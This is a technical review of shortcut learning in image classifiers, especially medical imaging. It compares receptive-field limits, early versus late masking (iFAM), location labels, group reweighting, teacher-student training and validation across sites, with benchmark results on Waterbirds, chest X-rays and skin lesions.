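If a shortcut lies outside the diseased area, a network should do better when it learns to ignore everything outside that area. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, using chest X-rays with masks marking the relevant area. One task was to detect an enlarged heart in images from two hospital collections, with a circular mask that excluded the edges of the image. The other was to detect pneumonia, with masks made from boxes that experts had drawn around the signs of disease.

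In the training set, 90% of the sick patients came from one hospital, or from one of two X-ray views (front to back or back to front), and the test set reversed the link. Viviano and colleagues also built versions with no such link. They compared ordinary training with five methods:

- shuffling the pixels outside the mask in the training images
- penalising differences between the features of an intact image and a shuffled one
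- training the features so that a second network could not tell the two apart
- penalising the gradient outside the mask, in two variants called GradMask and Right for the Right Reasons.

The scores are AUCs, with 0.5 for guessing:

| Training method | Heart, hospital linked | Heart, no link | Pneumonia, view linked | Pneumonia, no link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
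| Shuffled surroundings | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Matched features | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Second network | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| Right for the Right Reasons | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.75 |

Several methods helped when the link reversed, but most had no effect or did harm when there was no link. On pneumonia, GradMask raised the AUC from 0.20 with ordinary training to 0.49. A network that had learned nothing would score 0.50, so this gain shows only that the network had stopped following the view. Matching the features raised the AUC to 0.68, but lowered it by 16 points when there was no link.

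Viviano and colleagues also made saliency maps and measured how much the most important pixels overlapped with the mask. In a toy task with a misleading box in the corner of each image, greater overlap went with higher accuracy on new data. This did not hold on the X-rays, where matching the features raised the pneumonia AUC from 0.20 to 0.68 while the overlap, on one standard kind of map, fell from 0.05 to 0.02.

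They suggest that the cause of poor generalisation may not always be spatial. A hospital's equipment or the X-ray view changes how the heart and lungs look, so the spurious feature is also present inside the mask. Another explanation is that saliency maps may not reliably show what a network uses, and this experiment can't distinguish between the two. The datasets were also small and the shifts extreme. Even so, if removing the surroundings doesn't remove a shortcut, keeping them out of the lesion's features is unlikely to remove it either.

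### When there is more than one shortcut

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, found that suppressing one shortcut can make a network rely more on another. In their UrbanCars dataset, the task is to identify a car's body type, which is correlated with both the background and a second object in the picture. In a later test on the same dataset, a method that gives extra weight to misclassified training images removed the accuracy loss from unusual backgrounds but increased the loss from unusual second objects to 16.4 points.

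That test comes from Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, which offers an explanation. In Alavi's linear model, each feature adds to the score when it points to the correct class and subtracts when it doesn't, and the answer is right if the total is positive. Suppose the bird counts 2, the background 3 and a watermark 4:

| Misleading features in the image | Score with both shortcuts | Score without the background |
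|---|---|---|
| None | 2 + 3 + 4 = 9 | 6 |
| Background | 2 − 3 + 4 = 3 | 6 |
| Watermark | 2 + 3 − 4 = 1 | −2 |
| Both | 2 − 3 − 4 = −5 | −2 |

Once the background is removed, the network misclassifies images with a misleading watermark. The watermark's weight has not changed, but the background no longer outweighs it. The lowest score in the table still rises, from −5 to −2, and Alavi proved that in this model, removing more shortcuts never lowers worst-group accuracy.

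Alavi found the same pattern in a version of Waterbirds with a stock-photo watermark. Training with swapped backgrounds raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. In a harder test with eight artificial shortcuts, removing four of them lowered accuracy by 42 points on images where only the other four were misleading.

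Gradient starvation could also strengthen the remaining shortcut, because removing a strong feature leaves more gradient for the others, including spurious ones.

Narrowing the receptive field removes only some shortcuts, so it could leave others in place or make the network rely on them more. For example, it might block a cue that depends on the image's layout and leave scanner noise as the easiest remaining cue. None of these papers tested that directly. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, points out that tests of a remedy usually check only the shortcuts researchers already know about, so a switch from one shortcut to another would be easy to miss.

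Some remedies don't have this side effect. When Stojnić and colleagues trained features not to encode JPEG settings, the features also became less sensitive to other camera and processing traces. This is plausible if all these traces share a fine pixel signal, whereas a background and a watermark have little in common.

### Comparing the core and spurious features

The two diagnoses are compatible because they concern different tasks. Let $w_{\text{core}}$ be the width of the smallest patch from which a network could recognise the core feature, and $w_{\text{spurious}}$ the same for the spurious one. A receptive field of width $r$ keeps the first and blocks the second only if

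$$w_{\text{core}} \le r < w_{\text{spurious}}$$

If the spurious feature fits into a smaller patch than the feature the network should learn, any receptive field large enough to capture the intended feature can also capture the spurious one. Water is a local feature in this sense, even when it fills most of a photograph, because a small patch of it is recognisable.

| Core feature | Spurious feature | Example | Likely effect of a narrow field |
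|---|---|---|---|
| Local | Wide | Small retinal deposits; position in the frame | Helps |
| Local | Local | Cancer cells; scanner noise | Leaves the shortcut in place |
| Wide | Local | Enlarged heart; hospital marker | Makes the shortcut more attractive |
| Wide | Wide | Enlarged heart; X-ray view | Weakens both |

Limiting the receptive field was designed for the first combination. Drusen, the small deposits under the retina, fit into a 33-pixel patch. If one clinic's diseased scans were always off-centre, a BagNet could use that fact only near the edge of the image. The needle CAMELYON result also fits this combination if the wider networks learned misleading patterns larger than a cell, but Pawlowski and colleagues did not establish that they did.

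Any receptive field wide enough to capture cancer cells also captures scanner noise, so the remedy has to come from the data, for instance from using slides scanned on several machines or altering the images to hide the scanner's effects but not signs of the disease.

The texture literature applies to the third combination. A narrow field makes an enlarged heart harder to recognise, but a hospital's metal marker fits into a patch or two and remains as easy to detect as before. Penalising the network for relying on small patches, or for agreeing with a BagNet, at least discourages it from using the marker.

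In video, the receptive field can be limited in time instead of space. The action is the core feature and extends over many frames, while the scenery is visible in one. Bahng and colleagues trained a network with a field of 19 frames to differ from one limited to single frames. They tested it on ten actions performed by mime artists without the usual props and places. Accuracy rose from 18.9% to 22.4%, where guessing would give 10%, so most of the problem remained.

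For the last combination, suppose that most patients with enlarged hearts had their X-rays taken from front to back, as often happens when someone is too ill to stand. That view also makes a healthy heart look larger, because the heart is further from the detector. The core and spurious features then involve the same measurement across the chest, so no receptive field size can separate them. A narrow field would make both harder to use and push the network towards a third cue, such as the letters "AP" that mark the view on many films. Training on images in which the view doesn't predict the disease would help more.

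## Can a network see the whole image and still decide from one region?

A network can do this if it uses the whole image only to choose a region and then classifies from the pixels in that region alone. On bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, this works much better than the more common method of masking the background in the network's final features. It helps less when the spurious feature lies inside the chosen region, as a chest tube often does. Other remedies change the labels, the loss or the final layer without changing what the network sees. Some of these work as well or better, but most need extra annotation.

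### Context for finding an object but not for classifying it

A brown shape a few pixels wide on a lake could be a duck or a piece of driftwood, and the surrounding water helps a network work out which. Once the network has found the bird, though, the water mostly pushes it towards the answer "waterbird". A fixed receptive field can't include the water while the network finds the bird and then exclude it while the network classifies the bird, because the field stays the same size for both steps.

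Some researchers want the final decision to use the context as well as the object. *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly* (2024) points out that some classes are hard to recognise from the object alone, and argues against dismissing every frequent pairing of object and background as spurious. Its method models the object separately from the full image, then uses both. *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (2025) takes the same approach and reports better results on familiar and unfamiliar backgrounds, even without further training. Both methods locate the object before classifying it.

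### Why late masking fails

With late masking, the network processes the whole image and then multiplies each final feature by a mask weight. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations*, by Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, identifies two ways the background can still affect the decision. The features at the bird may already contain information about the water, because their receptive fields are wide. The mask weights are also usually soft, so background positions keep a little influence. If the background fills 90% of the positions with a weight of 0.05 each, and the bird fills the rest with a weight of 1 each, the background still supplies 31% of the total weight.

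Early masking removes the background before the network computes any features. In a vision transformer, this means changing the self-attention in every layer:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{D}}+M\right)V$$

The product $QK^\top$ contains a score for every pair of patches, $D$ is the length of the vectors that produce the scores, and $V$ holds the information that patches pass on. The entry $M_{ij}$ is minus infinity if patch $i$ or patch $j$ is outside the mask, and 0 otherwise. Softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results, so a score of minus infinity becomes a weight of exactly zero.

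Suppose a bird patch has an attention score of 2 with itself, 1 with another bird patch and 3 with a patch of water. Without a mask, the attention weights are 24%, 9% and 67%, so most of the information comes from the water. With the mask, they are 73%, 27% and 0%. A single unmasked layer would let information from the water into the bird patches, and later layers would spread it.

Even a perfect mask leaves a large error if the network applies it too late. The clearest comparison gives both kinds of network the bird's true outline, so only the timing of the mask differs. On Waterbirds, Aniraj and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 97.2% with early masking and 84.0% with late masking. On their second test, Waterbird200, a network trained on ordinary photographs of 200 bird species has to name the species of birds shown on misleading backgrounds. Accuracy was 88.8% with early masking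 and 74.8% with late masking, although the two were within a point of each other on ordinary photographs.

The network also has to train with the mask. *Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision Models* (2023), an earlier paper on the same question, tested a ConvNeXt on birds with misleading backgrounds. The ConvNeXt's accuracy was 55.8% without masks, 67.1% with masks at test time only, and 77.3% with masks in both training and testing.

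### How iFAM chooses the region

True outlines are rarely available for new images. Aniraj and colleagues' system, iFAM, learns to choose the region from class labels alone:

1. A transformer processes the whole image and divides it into a chosen number of foreground parts, plus background. It does this by comparing each patch with a learned prototype of each part, such as a head or a wing. All classes share the same prototypes.
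2. iFAM assigns each patch to a single part or to the background, then merges the foreground parts into a yes-or-no mask.
3. Another transformer classifies the image from the chosen patches only, using the attention mask described above.

The yes-or-no choice is a problem for gradient descent. If a patch's foreground weight rises from 0.60 to 0.61, the mask stays the same, so the gradient is zero. iFAM uses a straight-through gradient, which applies the hard mask when computing the prediction but calculates the gradient as if the mask were soft. Training can then use errors in the final classification to improve the choice of patches.

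This design guarantees that the classifier never receives pixels from outside the mask, but the mask itself can still carry information about the background because the first transformer sees the whole image. In principle, that transformer could keep the upper half of every bird on water and the lower half of every bird on land, and the classifier could infer the background from which half was kept. Extra loss terms discourage this by favouring coherent parts that stay consistent across images.

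### Results on birds, pets and everyday objects

MetaShift is a cat-or-dog task in which most training dogs are outdoors and most training cats indoors, while all the test images are indoors. Aniraj and colleagues removed or changed parts of iFAM to see which ones mattered:

| Version | Ordinary bird photographs | Waterbird200 | MetaShift, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full iFAM, four parts | 90.1% | 86.1% | 88.6% |
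| Soft masks | 90.6% | 85.7% | 86.3% |
| Classifying transformer frozen | 89.1% | 83.7% | 85.0% |
| One part, no part-shaping losses | 90.3% | 80.2% | 79.1% |
| No second stage (late masking) | 89.1% | 76.0% | 75.5% |

Removing the second stage lowered performance the most. Replacing hard masks with soft ones lowered scores by only 0.4 and 2.3 points on the two tests with changed backgrounds. These results suggest that when the mask is applied matters far more than whether it is hard or soft, although Aniraj and colleagues conclude that strict removal of the masked regions is necessary.

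On Waterbirds, iFAM reached a worst-group accuracy of 97.0%. This is weak evidence that masking helps, because DINOv2, the pre-trained transformer iFAM uses, reached 95.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. Waterbird200 is a more informative test. DINOv2 scored 68.4% on it after fine-tuning and 76.6% with its features frozen, and iFAM scored about 10 points higher than the frozen version.

On the ImageNet-9 Backgrounds Challenge, iFAM has a BG-GAP of 2.4 points, compared with 6.0 for DINOv2. Nearly all of the improvement came from images with random backgrounds, where accuracy rose from 87.1% to 91.1%. Accuracy on the original images fell slightly, from 98.1% to 97.5%.

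### When the first stage keeps the wrong parts

The first stage can select a spurious object as one of its parts. When the number of parts on MetaShift was eight instead of four, one part captured indoor surroundings, which are correlated with cats in the training set. Worst-group accuracy was then 78.8%, only 3.3 points above late masking.

Because the parts are visible, a user can inspect a few images and delete a bad part without retraining. Deleting the indoor part raised worst-group accuracy to 81.7%, and also dropping patches unusually far from their part's prototype raised it to 83.0%, still well below the result with four parts. So although iFAM needs no shortcut labels for training, choosing the number of parts well probably requires some test images in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

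The two passes also add computation. Aniraj and colleagues estimate 22.8 billion operations per image, compared with 17.5 billion for an ordinary transformer of the same type. This assumes that the object covers 30% of the patches and that the second pass skips the rest. The second pass can't skip patches during training, because the straight-through gradient requires the whole image.

### Chest tubes and location labels

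A network trained to detect a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) may instead detect the chest tube used to treat it. *Automated Identification of Challenging Samples* (2024) found a pattern of errors consistent with this shortcut. X-rays that the network labelled positive, whether correctly or not, contained support devices more often, and the cases it missed often had none.

Saab, Hooper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Reliance on Spurious Features in Medical Image Classification with Spatial Specificity*, changed the labels instead of the architecture. An ordinary label gives one bit of information, whether the disease is present. A box around the disease gives its rough location, and an outline gives its exact location. The table shows their results on the SIIM-ACR dataset, along with others that Aniraj and colleagues report for it. Worst-group AUC measures performance in the subgroup where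 the shortcut does the most harm:

| Method | Overall AUC | Worst-group AUC |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, image labels | 0.909 | 0.455 |
| Late masking | 0.926 | 0.481 |
| Just Train Twice | 0.926 | 0.559 |
| GEORGE | 0.920 | 0.634 |
| iFAM, eight parts | 0.921 | 0.659 |
| iFAM after removing a part and unusual patches | 0.911 | 0.690 |
| Trained with boxes | 0.924 | 0.720 |
| Trained with outlines | 0.933 | 0.820 |

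(Just Train Twice gives extra weight to images that a preliminary network misclassified. GEORGE looks for hidden subgroups by clustering the network's features, then protects the worst one.)

The overall AUCs differ by less than 0.03, so the failure barely shows in them. In the worst group, iFAM clearly beat late masking but only narrowly beat GEORGE, which used a ResNet-50 instead of a transformer pre-trained on medical images. Masking is weak here because the tube runs into the chest and can lie within the region the network has to use. Removing the central chest from that region, where tubes are common and signs of a collapsed lung are rare, raised worst-group AUC by 0.014 but lowered overall AUC by 0.015.

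Outlines probably work better because they also provide labels for the tube. With an image label, every pixel of a positive X-ray counts as positive, including the tube. With an outline, tube pixels outside the affected area count as negative, so responding to the tube increases the loss. Similarly, in Saab and colleagues' theory, more precise labels reduce the statistical link between the abnormal pixels and the spurious ones. They saw the same trend for melanoma, where outlines gave an AUC of 0.73 and image labels did worse than chance.

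Location annotations have worked less well when used only to penalise attention to the wrong area. *The Importance of Background Information for Out of Distribution Generalization* (2022) found that medical classifiers trained this way did no better than ordinary ones, which fits the mixed results of Viviano and colleagues. Training the network to predict the location may be a better use of the same annotations than penalising attention outside it.

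Drawing outlines takes more work than labeling whole images, but Hooper, Chen and colleagues argue in *A case for reframing automated medical image classification as segmentation* that training segmentation networks takes much less work than it used to. When very few images had location labels, Saab and colleagues raised AUC by another 0.05 with methods that also learn from the images without them.

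### Penalising evidence from the background

Setpal and Liu proposed a loss for convolutional networks that uses object masks in training but not afterwards. It relies on the fact that, with mean pooling and a linear final layer, each position makes a separate contribution to the score. For the correct class $t$ and another class $k$, let $C_{tk}$ be a position's contribution to the difference between their scores. The loss for one image is

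$$\log \sum_k \exp\left(-\sum_{\text{object}} C_{tk} + \sum_{\text{background}} |C_{tk}|\right)$$

Ordinary cross-entropy has $-C_{tk}$ in both sums, so it rewards helpful evidence from anywhere. The absolute value penalises background evidence whether it helps or harms.

Suppose there are two classes and the object puts the correct one ahead by 1 point. If the background contributes nothing, ordinary cross-entropy and the new loss are both 0.31. If the background adds 2 points to that lead, cross-entropy falls to 0.05, but the new loss rises to 1.31.

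Setpal and Liu tested the loss with a ResNet-50. In their version of Waterbirds, every training bird has its usual background, so the scores are not comparable with iFAM's. Spawrious contains generated pictures of dogs in unfamiliar combinations of breed and scene, and ImageNet-BG contains ImageNet objects with replaced backgrounds:

| Training method | Waterbirds, usual backgrounds | Waterbirds, swapped | ImageNet-BG | Spawrious, hardest |
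|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.7% | 41.7% | 74.8% | 81.5% |
| Backgrounds removed in training only | 91.2% | 61.7% | 72.9% | 78.5% |
| New loss | 94.4% | 73.3% | 75.8% | 87.5% |
| New loss, inaccurate masks | 92.1% | 72.6% | 74.9% | 82.2% |
| Objects pasted onto other backgrounds | 96.0% | 90.6% | 72.8% | 43.0% |

The new loss beat ordinary training on all three tests with changed backgrounds. Setpal and Liu say that it tolerates inaccurate masks, and this holds for Waterbirds. On the other two tests, though, almost all of the gain disappeared when they distorted the masks to overlap only about half with the originals. Pasting birds onto new backgrounds worked best on Waterbirds, where it closely imitates the test, but made results on the hardest Spawrious test much worse.

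The networks still used a good deal of context. On 15 ImageNet classes with strong context, the ordinary network classified 82% of images correctly even when a grey mask hid the object. The new loss reduced this to 50%, but also lowered accuracy on the intact images from 95.8% to 91.4%.

One reason may be that the loss, like late masking, acts on the final feature map. It reduces the weight of background positions but does not remove background information that has already reached the object's features. Setpal and Liu say the method does not extend naturally to transformers, because attention mixes information from different patches.

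### Reweighting groups and retraining the last layer

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) trains the network to reduce the loss on the worst-performing group instead of the average loss. It needs a group label for every training image, such as "waterbird on land". Last-layer retraining keeps the features from ordinary training and fits a new final layer on a small set of images with equal numbers from each group.

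Izmailov and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with ordinary training, 90.6% with group DRO, and 91.1% when the last layer was retrained after ordinary training. Retraining the last layer after group DRO gave 90.0%, so group DRO had apparently learned no better features than ordinary training and had mainly learned to weight them better. On chest X-rays where drains served as a shortcut, last-layer retraining often brought little improvement.

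Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested the method on photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign training images showed a coloured patch stuck to the skin, and none of the malignant ones did. To complete the groups, they added patches digitally to some malignant validation and test images:

| Group | Ordinary training | After last-layer retraining |
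|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100.0% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues report that worst-group accuracy rose from 64.4% to 85.8%, but the second figure is for the group that had been worst before retraining. The lowest group accuracy after retraining was 77.7%, for benign lesions without a patch, so worst-group accuracy rose by 13 points, not 21. Both classes were also easier to classify with a patch than without one. The new layer may have learned to tell real patches from added ones, which would be another shortcut.

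They also found individual features that responded to the lesion when there was no patch, but to the patch instead when there was one. A new final layer can reduce the weight of such a feature but can't separate its two roles.

### Learning from a teacher trained on clean data

Boland and colleagues first train a "teacher" network on a small set of images without the shortcut. A "student" network then trains on the larger, biased dataset while matching the teacher's predictions at the output and at several layers inside the network. Someone has to assemble the clean set, but doesn't have to label the shortcut in the images in the larger dataset.

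They added artificial shortcuts to chest X-rays and measured the gap in sensitivity (the share of sick patients detected) between images where the shortcut helped and images where it misled. The table shows the gaps when the shortcut matched the label in 95% of training images:

| Training method | Faint noise across the image | Small square in a fixed place |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.94 | 0.91 |
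| Group DRO | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Just Train Twice | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Teacher and student | 0.37 | 0.09 |

Noise covers the lesion as well as the background, so no object mask could remove it. The teacher substantially reduced the noise's effect, but a gap of 0.37 is still large. The comparison probably understates how well group DRO performs, because Boland and colleagues used recommended settings without tuning them, while Izmailov and colleagues tuned theirs.

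They also tested the student on X-rays from another institution. With a noise shortcut that always matched the label in training, the student had an AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.74 for a network trained on clean images. The teacher in these tests had trained on 20% of the original dataset. With only 5%, which was 56 images in the skin lesion dataset, the method reduced the bias less, but still substantially.

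### Rebalancing and disentanglement

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compares methods that need a shortcut label for every training image. Rebalancing shows the network the rarer combinations of disease and shortcut more often. Disentanglement splits the features into two groups, one for predicting the disease and one for predicting the shortcut, and penalises statistical dependence between them. The paper's measures of dependence include distance correlation and mutual information.

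One task was to detect fluid around the lungs, with the patient's sex as the shortcut. The other was to detect drusen in retinal scans, where the shortcut was a filter that removed a narrow band of fine detail. Each shortcut matched the label in 95% of training images. The table gives AUCs on test sets where the link was absent or reversed:

| Training method | Lung fluid, no link | Lung fluid, reversed | Drusen, no link | Drusen, reversed |
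|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Müller and Berens recommend combining rebalancing with distance correlation. On the X-rays, the combination beat rebalancing alone by only 0.01 on the reversed test, less than the variation between training runs. The benefit was clearer on the retinal scans. A simple classifier could detect the filter from the disease features with 80% accuracy after rebalancing alone, but only 55% after the combined method. Guessing would give 50%.

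Masking part of the image would not remove either shortcut, because sex affects the appearance of the whole chest and the filter changes fine detail everywhere in the scan.

### Annotation needs and scores on Waterbirds

The remedies differ most in what someone has to label before training:

| Remedy | Extra annotation |
|---|---|
| iFAM | None for training |
| Training with location labels | Boxes or outlines of the disease |
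| Setpal and Liu's loss | Object masks for training images, which another model can supply |
| Group DRO, rebalancing, disentanglement | Shortcut label for every training image |
| Last-layer retraining | Shortcut labels for a small balanced set |
| Teacher and student | A small set of images without the shortcut |

The methods in the first three rows do not require anyone to name the shortcut, but they help mainly when it lies outside the object. The other methods can also work against a shortcut that covers the whole image, if someone can label it or find images without it.

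The original Waterbirds dataset allows a direct comparison between iFAM and methods that let the network use the whole image. iFAM's worst-group accuracy was 97.0%, compared with the 91% that Izmailov and colleagues got from a ResNet-50 with group DRO or last-layer retraining. But they also reached 97.2% by retraining the last layer of a large ConvNeXt, whose features could still depend on the background. (Elsewhere in the paper, they report 94.3% for the same type of network, so small differences may depend on training settings.) On this dataset, a strong pre-trained network and a few images with group labels can therefore do about as well as hiding the background.

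## How should one choose and test a receptive field for a new task?

A developer can start from the size of the core feature, train the same network with several receptive fields around that size, and choose the one that performs best on data from another site. Held-out data from the training site is a poor basis for the choice because a shortcut usually works there too. Hiding the object or its surroundings can then help show which parts of the image the network relies on.

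### Estimate the size of the core feature

The developer first needs to find the width of the smallest patch in which the core feature is recognisable. One way is to show experts crops of increasing width and note the smallest width at which they can reliably name the label.

That width must be measured in pixels at the network's input resolution. Suppose a chest X-ray covers 350 millimetres and the network receives it at 224 pixels. Each pixel then spans about 1.6 millimetres, so a 20-millimetre nodule is 13 pixels wide and fits within a 33-pixel receptive field. At 1,024 pixels, the same nodule is 59 pixels wide, and the 33-pixel field covers only about half its width.

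Any suspected spurious feature needs the same estimate, since a narrow field can block it only if it is the wider of the two.

### Train one architecture at several field sizes

The estimate is only a starting point. In the U-Net tests, for example, some organs needed a field much wider than the organ itself. A reasonable set of fields to test would be half, one, two and four times the estimated width, plus the standard network. The receptive field formula shows which kernels and strides give each size.

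Everything else should stay the same, including the pooling, the image resolution and the approximate number of weights. Otherwise a difference in accuracy may not be due to context. Instance normalisation and squeeze-and-excitation blocks are best avoided because they bring in information from outside the receptive field.

Each field size also needs its own search for a good learning rate and other settings, with the same number of attempts. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020) tried 20 random combinations of settings for every method they compared. They repeated the study three times with new settings, starting weights and data splits, because a method can win through a lucky search.

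Testing with several random seeds is especially important when the test data come from a different source than the training data. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) compared ten networks that detected tumours in CAMELYON17 tissue images and differed only in their seed. The networks were about equally accurate on images from the training hospitals, but their accuracy differed on images from a new hospital.

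### Measure the effective field after training

Two networks with theoretical fields of 100 and 400 pixels may both end up with effective fields of about 20 pixels, as some of the blood vessel networks did. Similar scores would then be weak evidence about whether the task needs context, because neither network used much of it. The gradient method described earlier can detect this problem.

However, a gradient map can miss a leak, as it did with instance normalisation. A more direct check is to change the pixels outside one feature's theoretical receptive field and recompute the feature. If the limit is strict, the feature's value stays exactly the same.

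### Why same-site validation can select the shortcut

The problem is easy to calculate in Colored MNIST, a dataset of coloured handwritten digits. The digits are split into two classes, and 25% of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a network that uses only shape can be right at most 75% of the time. The data has three parts, called "domains", in which colour matches the label in 90%, 80% and 10% of images.

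A network that trains on the first two domains and uses only colour is right 85% of the time on new images from those domains, 10 points more than a perfect shape classifier. Choosing between the two by validation accuracy on such images would therefore favour the colour network, which is right only 10% of the time in the third domain.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three ways of choosing a model. The table shows accuracy in the third domain for ordinary training and for invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for features that support the same final classifier in every training domain:

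| Data for choosing the model | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training domains | 10.0% | 10.1% |
| Each training domain in turn, left out of training | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Held-out images from the third domain | 30.0% | 65.2% |

The search had produced IRM networks that were right about 65% of the time, but validation on the training domains rejected them. (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider the last method a fair benchmark, because it uses data from the test domain.)

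Leaving out a training domain did not help either, because colour predicts the same label in both domains. A second site is useful for choosing a model only if the spurious correlation is weaker or reversed there. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) reports a similar result for training. Adding a domain with the usual link between colour and label left a large difference between typical and worst-case accuracy, while adding one with the link reversed greatly reduced it.

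### Does validation on another site work better in practice?

Benchmark results differ on whether it is better to choose models by validating on the training domains or on other domains. Across the seven datasets that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested, ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy when they chose models on held-out images from the training domains, and 63.8% when they left out one domain at a time. Most of that gap comes from Colored MNIST, and without it the averages are 69.5% and 68.7%. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets with real changes in conditions such as new camera locations, reports that validation on other domains generally did as well as or better than validation on the training domains.

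Despite both results, same-site validation can still miss the best model. On wildlife photographs from new camera locations, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz got 47.2% accuracy when they chose the model using images from the training locations, and 52.7% when they used images from the new location. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) reports a gap of about 10% between the model chosen on familiar data and the best one available. For groups within one dataset, *Change is Hard* (2023) cites drops of over 20% in worst-group accuracy when models are chosen by average validation accuracy.

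Accuracy at the training sites sometimes conflicts with accuracy at a new site. Teney and colleagues retrained the last layer of their CAMELYON17 networks for one to ten passes through the data. In nearly all cases, the versions that did better at the training hospitals did worse at the new one, although the differences at the training hospitals were small. They also found inverse relationships in four of five other datasets, including Waterbirds. Studies that keep only the version with the best score at the training sites can't detect this, so it is worth saving several versions from each training run.

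A ranking can also change between sites. Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, trained two networks on one chest X-ray collection and tested them on another. For collapsed lungs, DenseNet-121 had a higher AUC than ResNet-50 on the original collection (0.935 vs. 0.914) but a lower one on the new collection (0.810 vs. 0.836). The confidence intervals overlap in both cases, and the first comparison used only 202 images, which had also been used to choose the models. The reversal is therefore weak evidence at best that rankings change between sites, and it is not evidence about field size because both networks have wide fields.

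Ideally, a developer would have one or more sites for training, another for choosing the receptive field, and another for the final test. The site used for choosing will give an optimistic score, because the developer picked the network that did best there. That site also needs enough cases from each group that matters. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) warns that with two validation images from a rare group, a model can get both right by luck. A model that guesses between two labels would get both right a quarter of the time, so about five of 20 such models would look perfect on that group.

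A developer with data from only one site can build test sets in which a suspected link is absent or reversed, as Müller and Berens did, or leave out images that contain the suspected cue. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports that chest X-ray classifiers performed worse when the test set excluded images with chest drains. Both methods require someone to label the cue.

### Hide the object or its surroundings

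Accuracy at a new site can reveal a failure but not its cause. Three tests help to locate the evidence a network uses:

- **Remove the object.** Accuracy above chance means that something else in the image predicts the label.
- **Swap the background.** A drop in accuracy, measured against a control set as in the Backgrounds Challenge, means that the network responds to the background.
- **Show the object alone.** High accuracy means that the network can manage without context.

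The first and third tests each have two versions, which measure different things. In one, the tester takes a network trained on whole images and gives it masked ones. If the network still predicts the label with the object hidden, it must be responding to something outside the object (or to the mask itself). If its accuracy falls to chance, the result is harder to interpret, because the unfamiliar black areas may have caused the drop, as they probably did in the PatchCamelyon test.

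In the other version, the tester trains a new network on masked images. This avoids testing a network on unfamiliar images and shows whether the remaining pixels contain enough information to predict the label. It does not show that a network trained on whole images uses that information, because that network might rely on the object instead.

Chance can also be too low a baseline. A patient's age may be visible in an X-ray, and age really does help predict some diseases. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024), in *Mask of truth*, predicted five chest conditions from birth year, sex and X-ray view alone, with AUCs from 0.60 to 0.77.

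### Skin lesions under a black box

In *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019) removed skin lesions from images in stages and trained new networks at each stage to distinguish malignant from benign cases. They first blacked out the lesion but kept its outline, then covered it with a rectangular box, and finally enlarged the box to hide about 70% of the image.

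A follow-up, Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020), in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, repeated the stages after replacing everything outside the lesion with the average training image. The networks trained on ISIC, a large public collection. The table gives AUCs in percent on ISIC and on another collection, the Atlas of Dermoscopy:

| Lesion | ISIC, real surroundings | ISIC, average surroundings | Atlas, real surroundings | Atlas, average surroundings |
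|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | 86.3 | 81.5 | 83.5 | 77.1 |
| Black, outline kept | 77.3 | 72.7 | 72.3 | 69.0 |
| Under a box | 77.1 | 67.0 | 71.3 | 67.2 |
| Under a large box | 71.1 | 59.8 | 71.5 | 64.1 |

With the large box, the networks still scored 71.1 on ISIC. Bissoto and colleagues cite a score of 67 for 157 dermatologists who could see the lesions, though on a different set of images. When the researchers gave a network completely black images, it scored 50, so the method was not producing a false signal.

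The black box used as a mask could itself help predict the diagnosis. With average surroundings, only the box varies between images, and the large box alone scored 59.8. It had a minimum size but grew to cover larger lesions, and its position followed the lesion, so it gave away some information about both size and position. Nearly half of the 21 points above chance could therefore have come from the box. Lesion size is a real sign of melanoma, but these collections don't photograph lesions at a standard scale, so a lesion's size in the image is not a reliable measure of its actual size.

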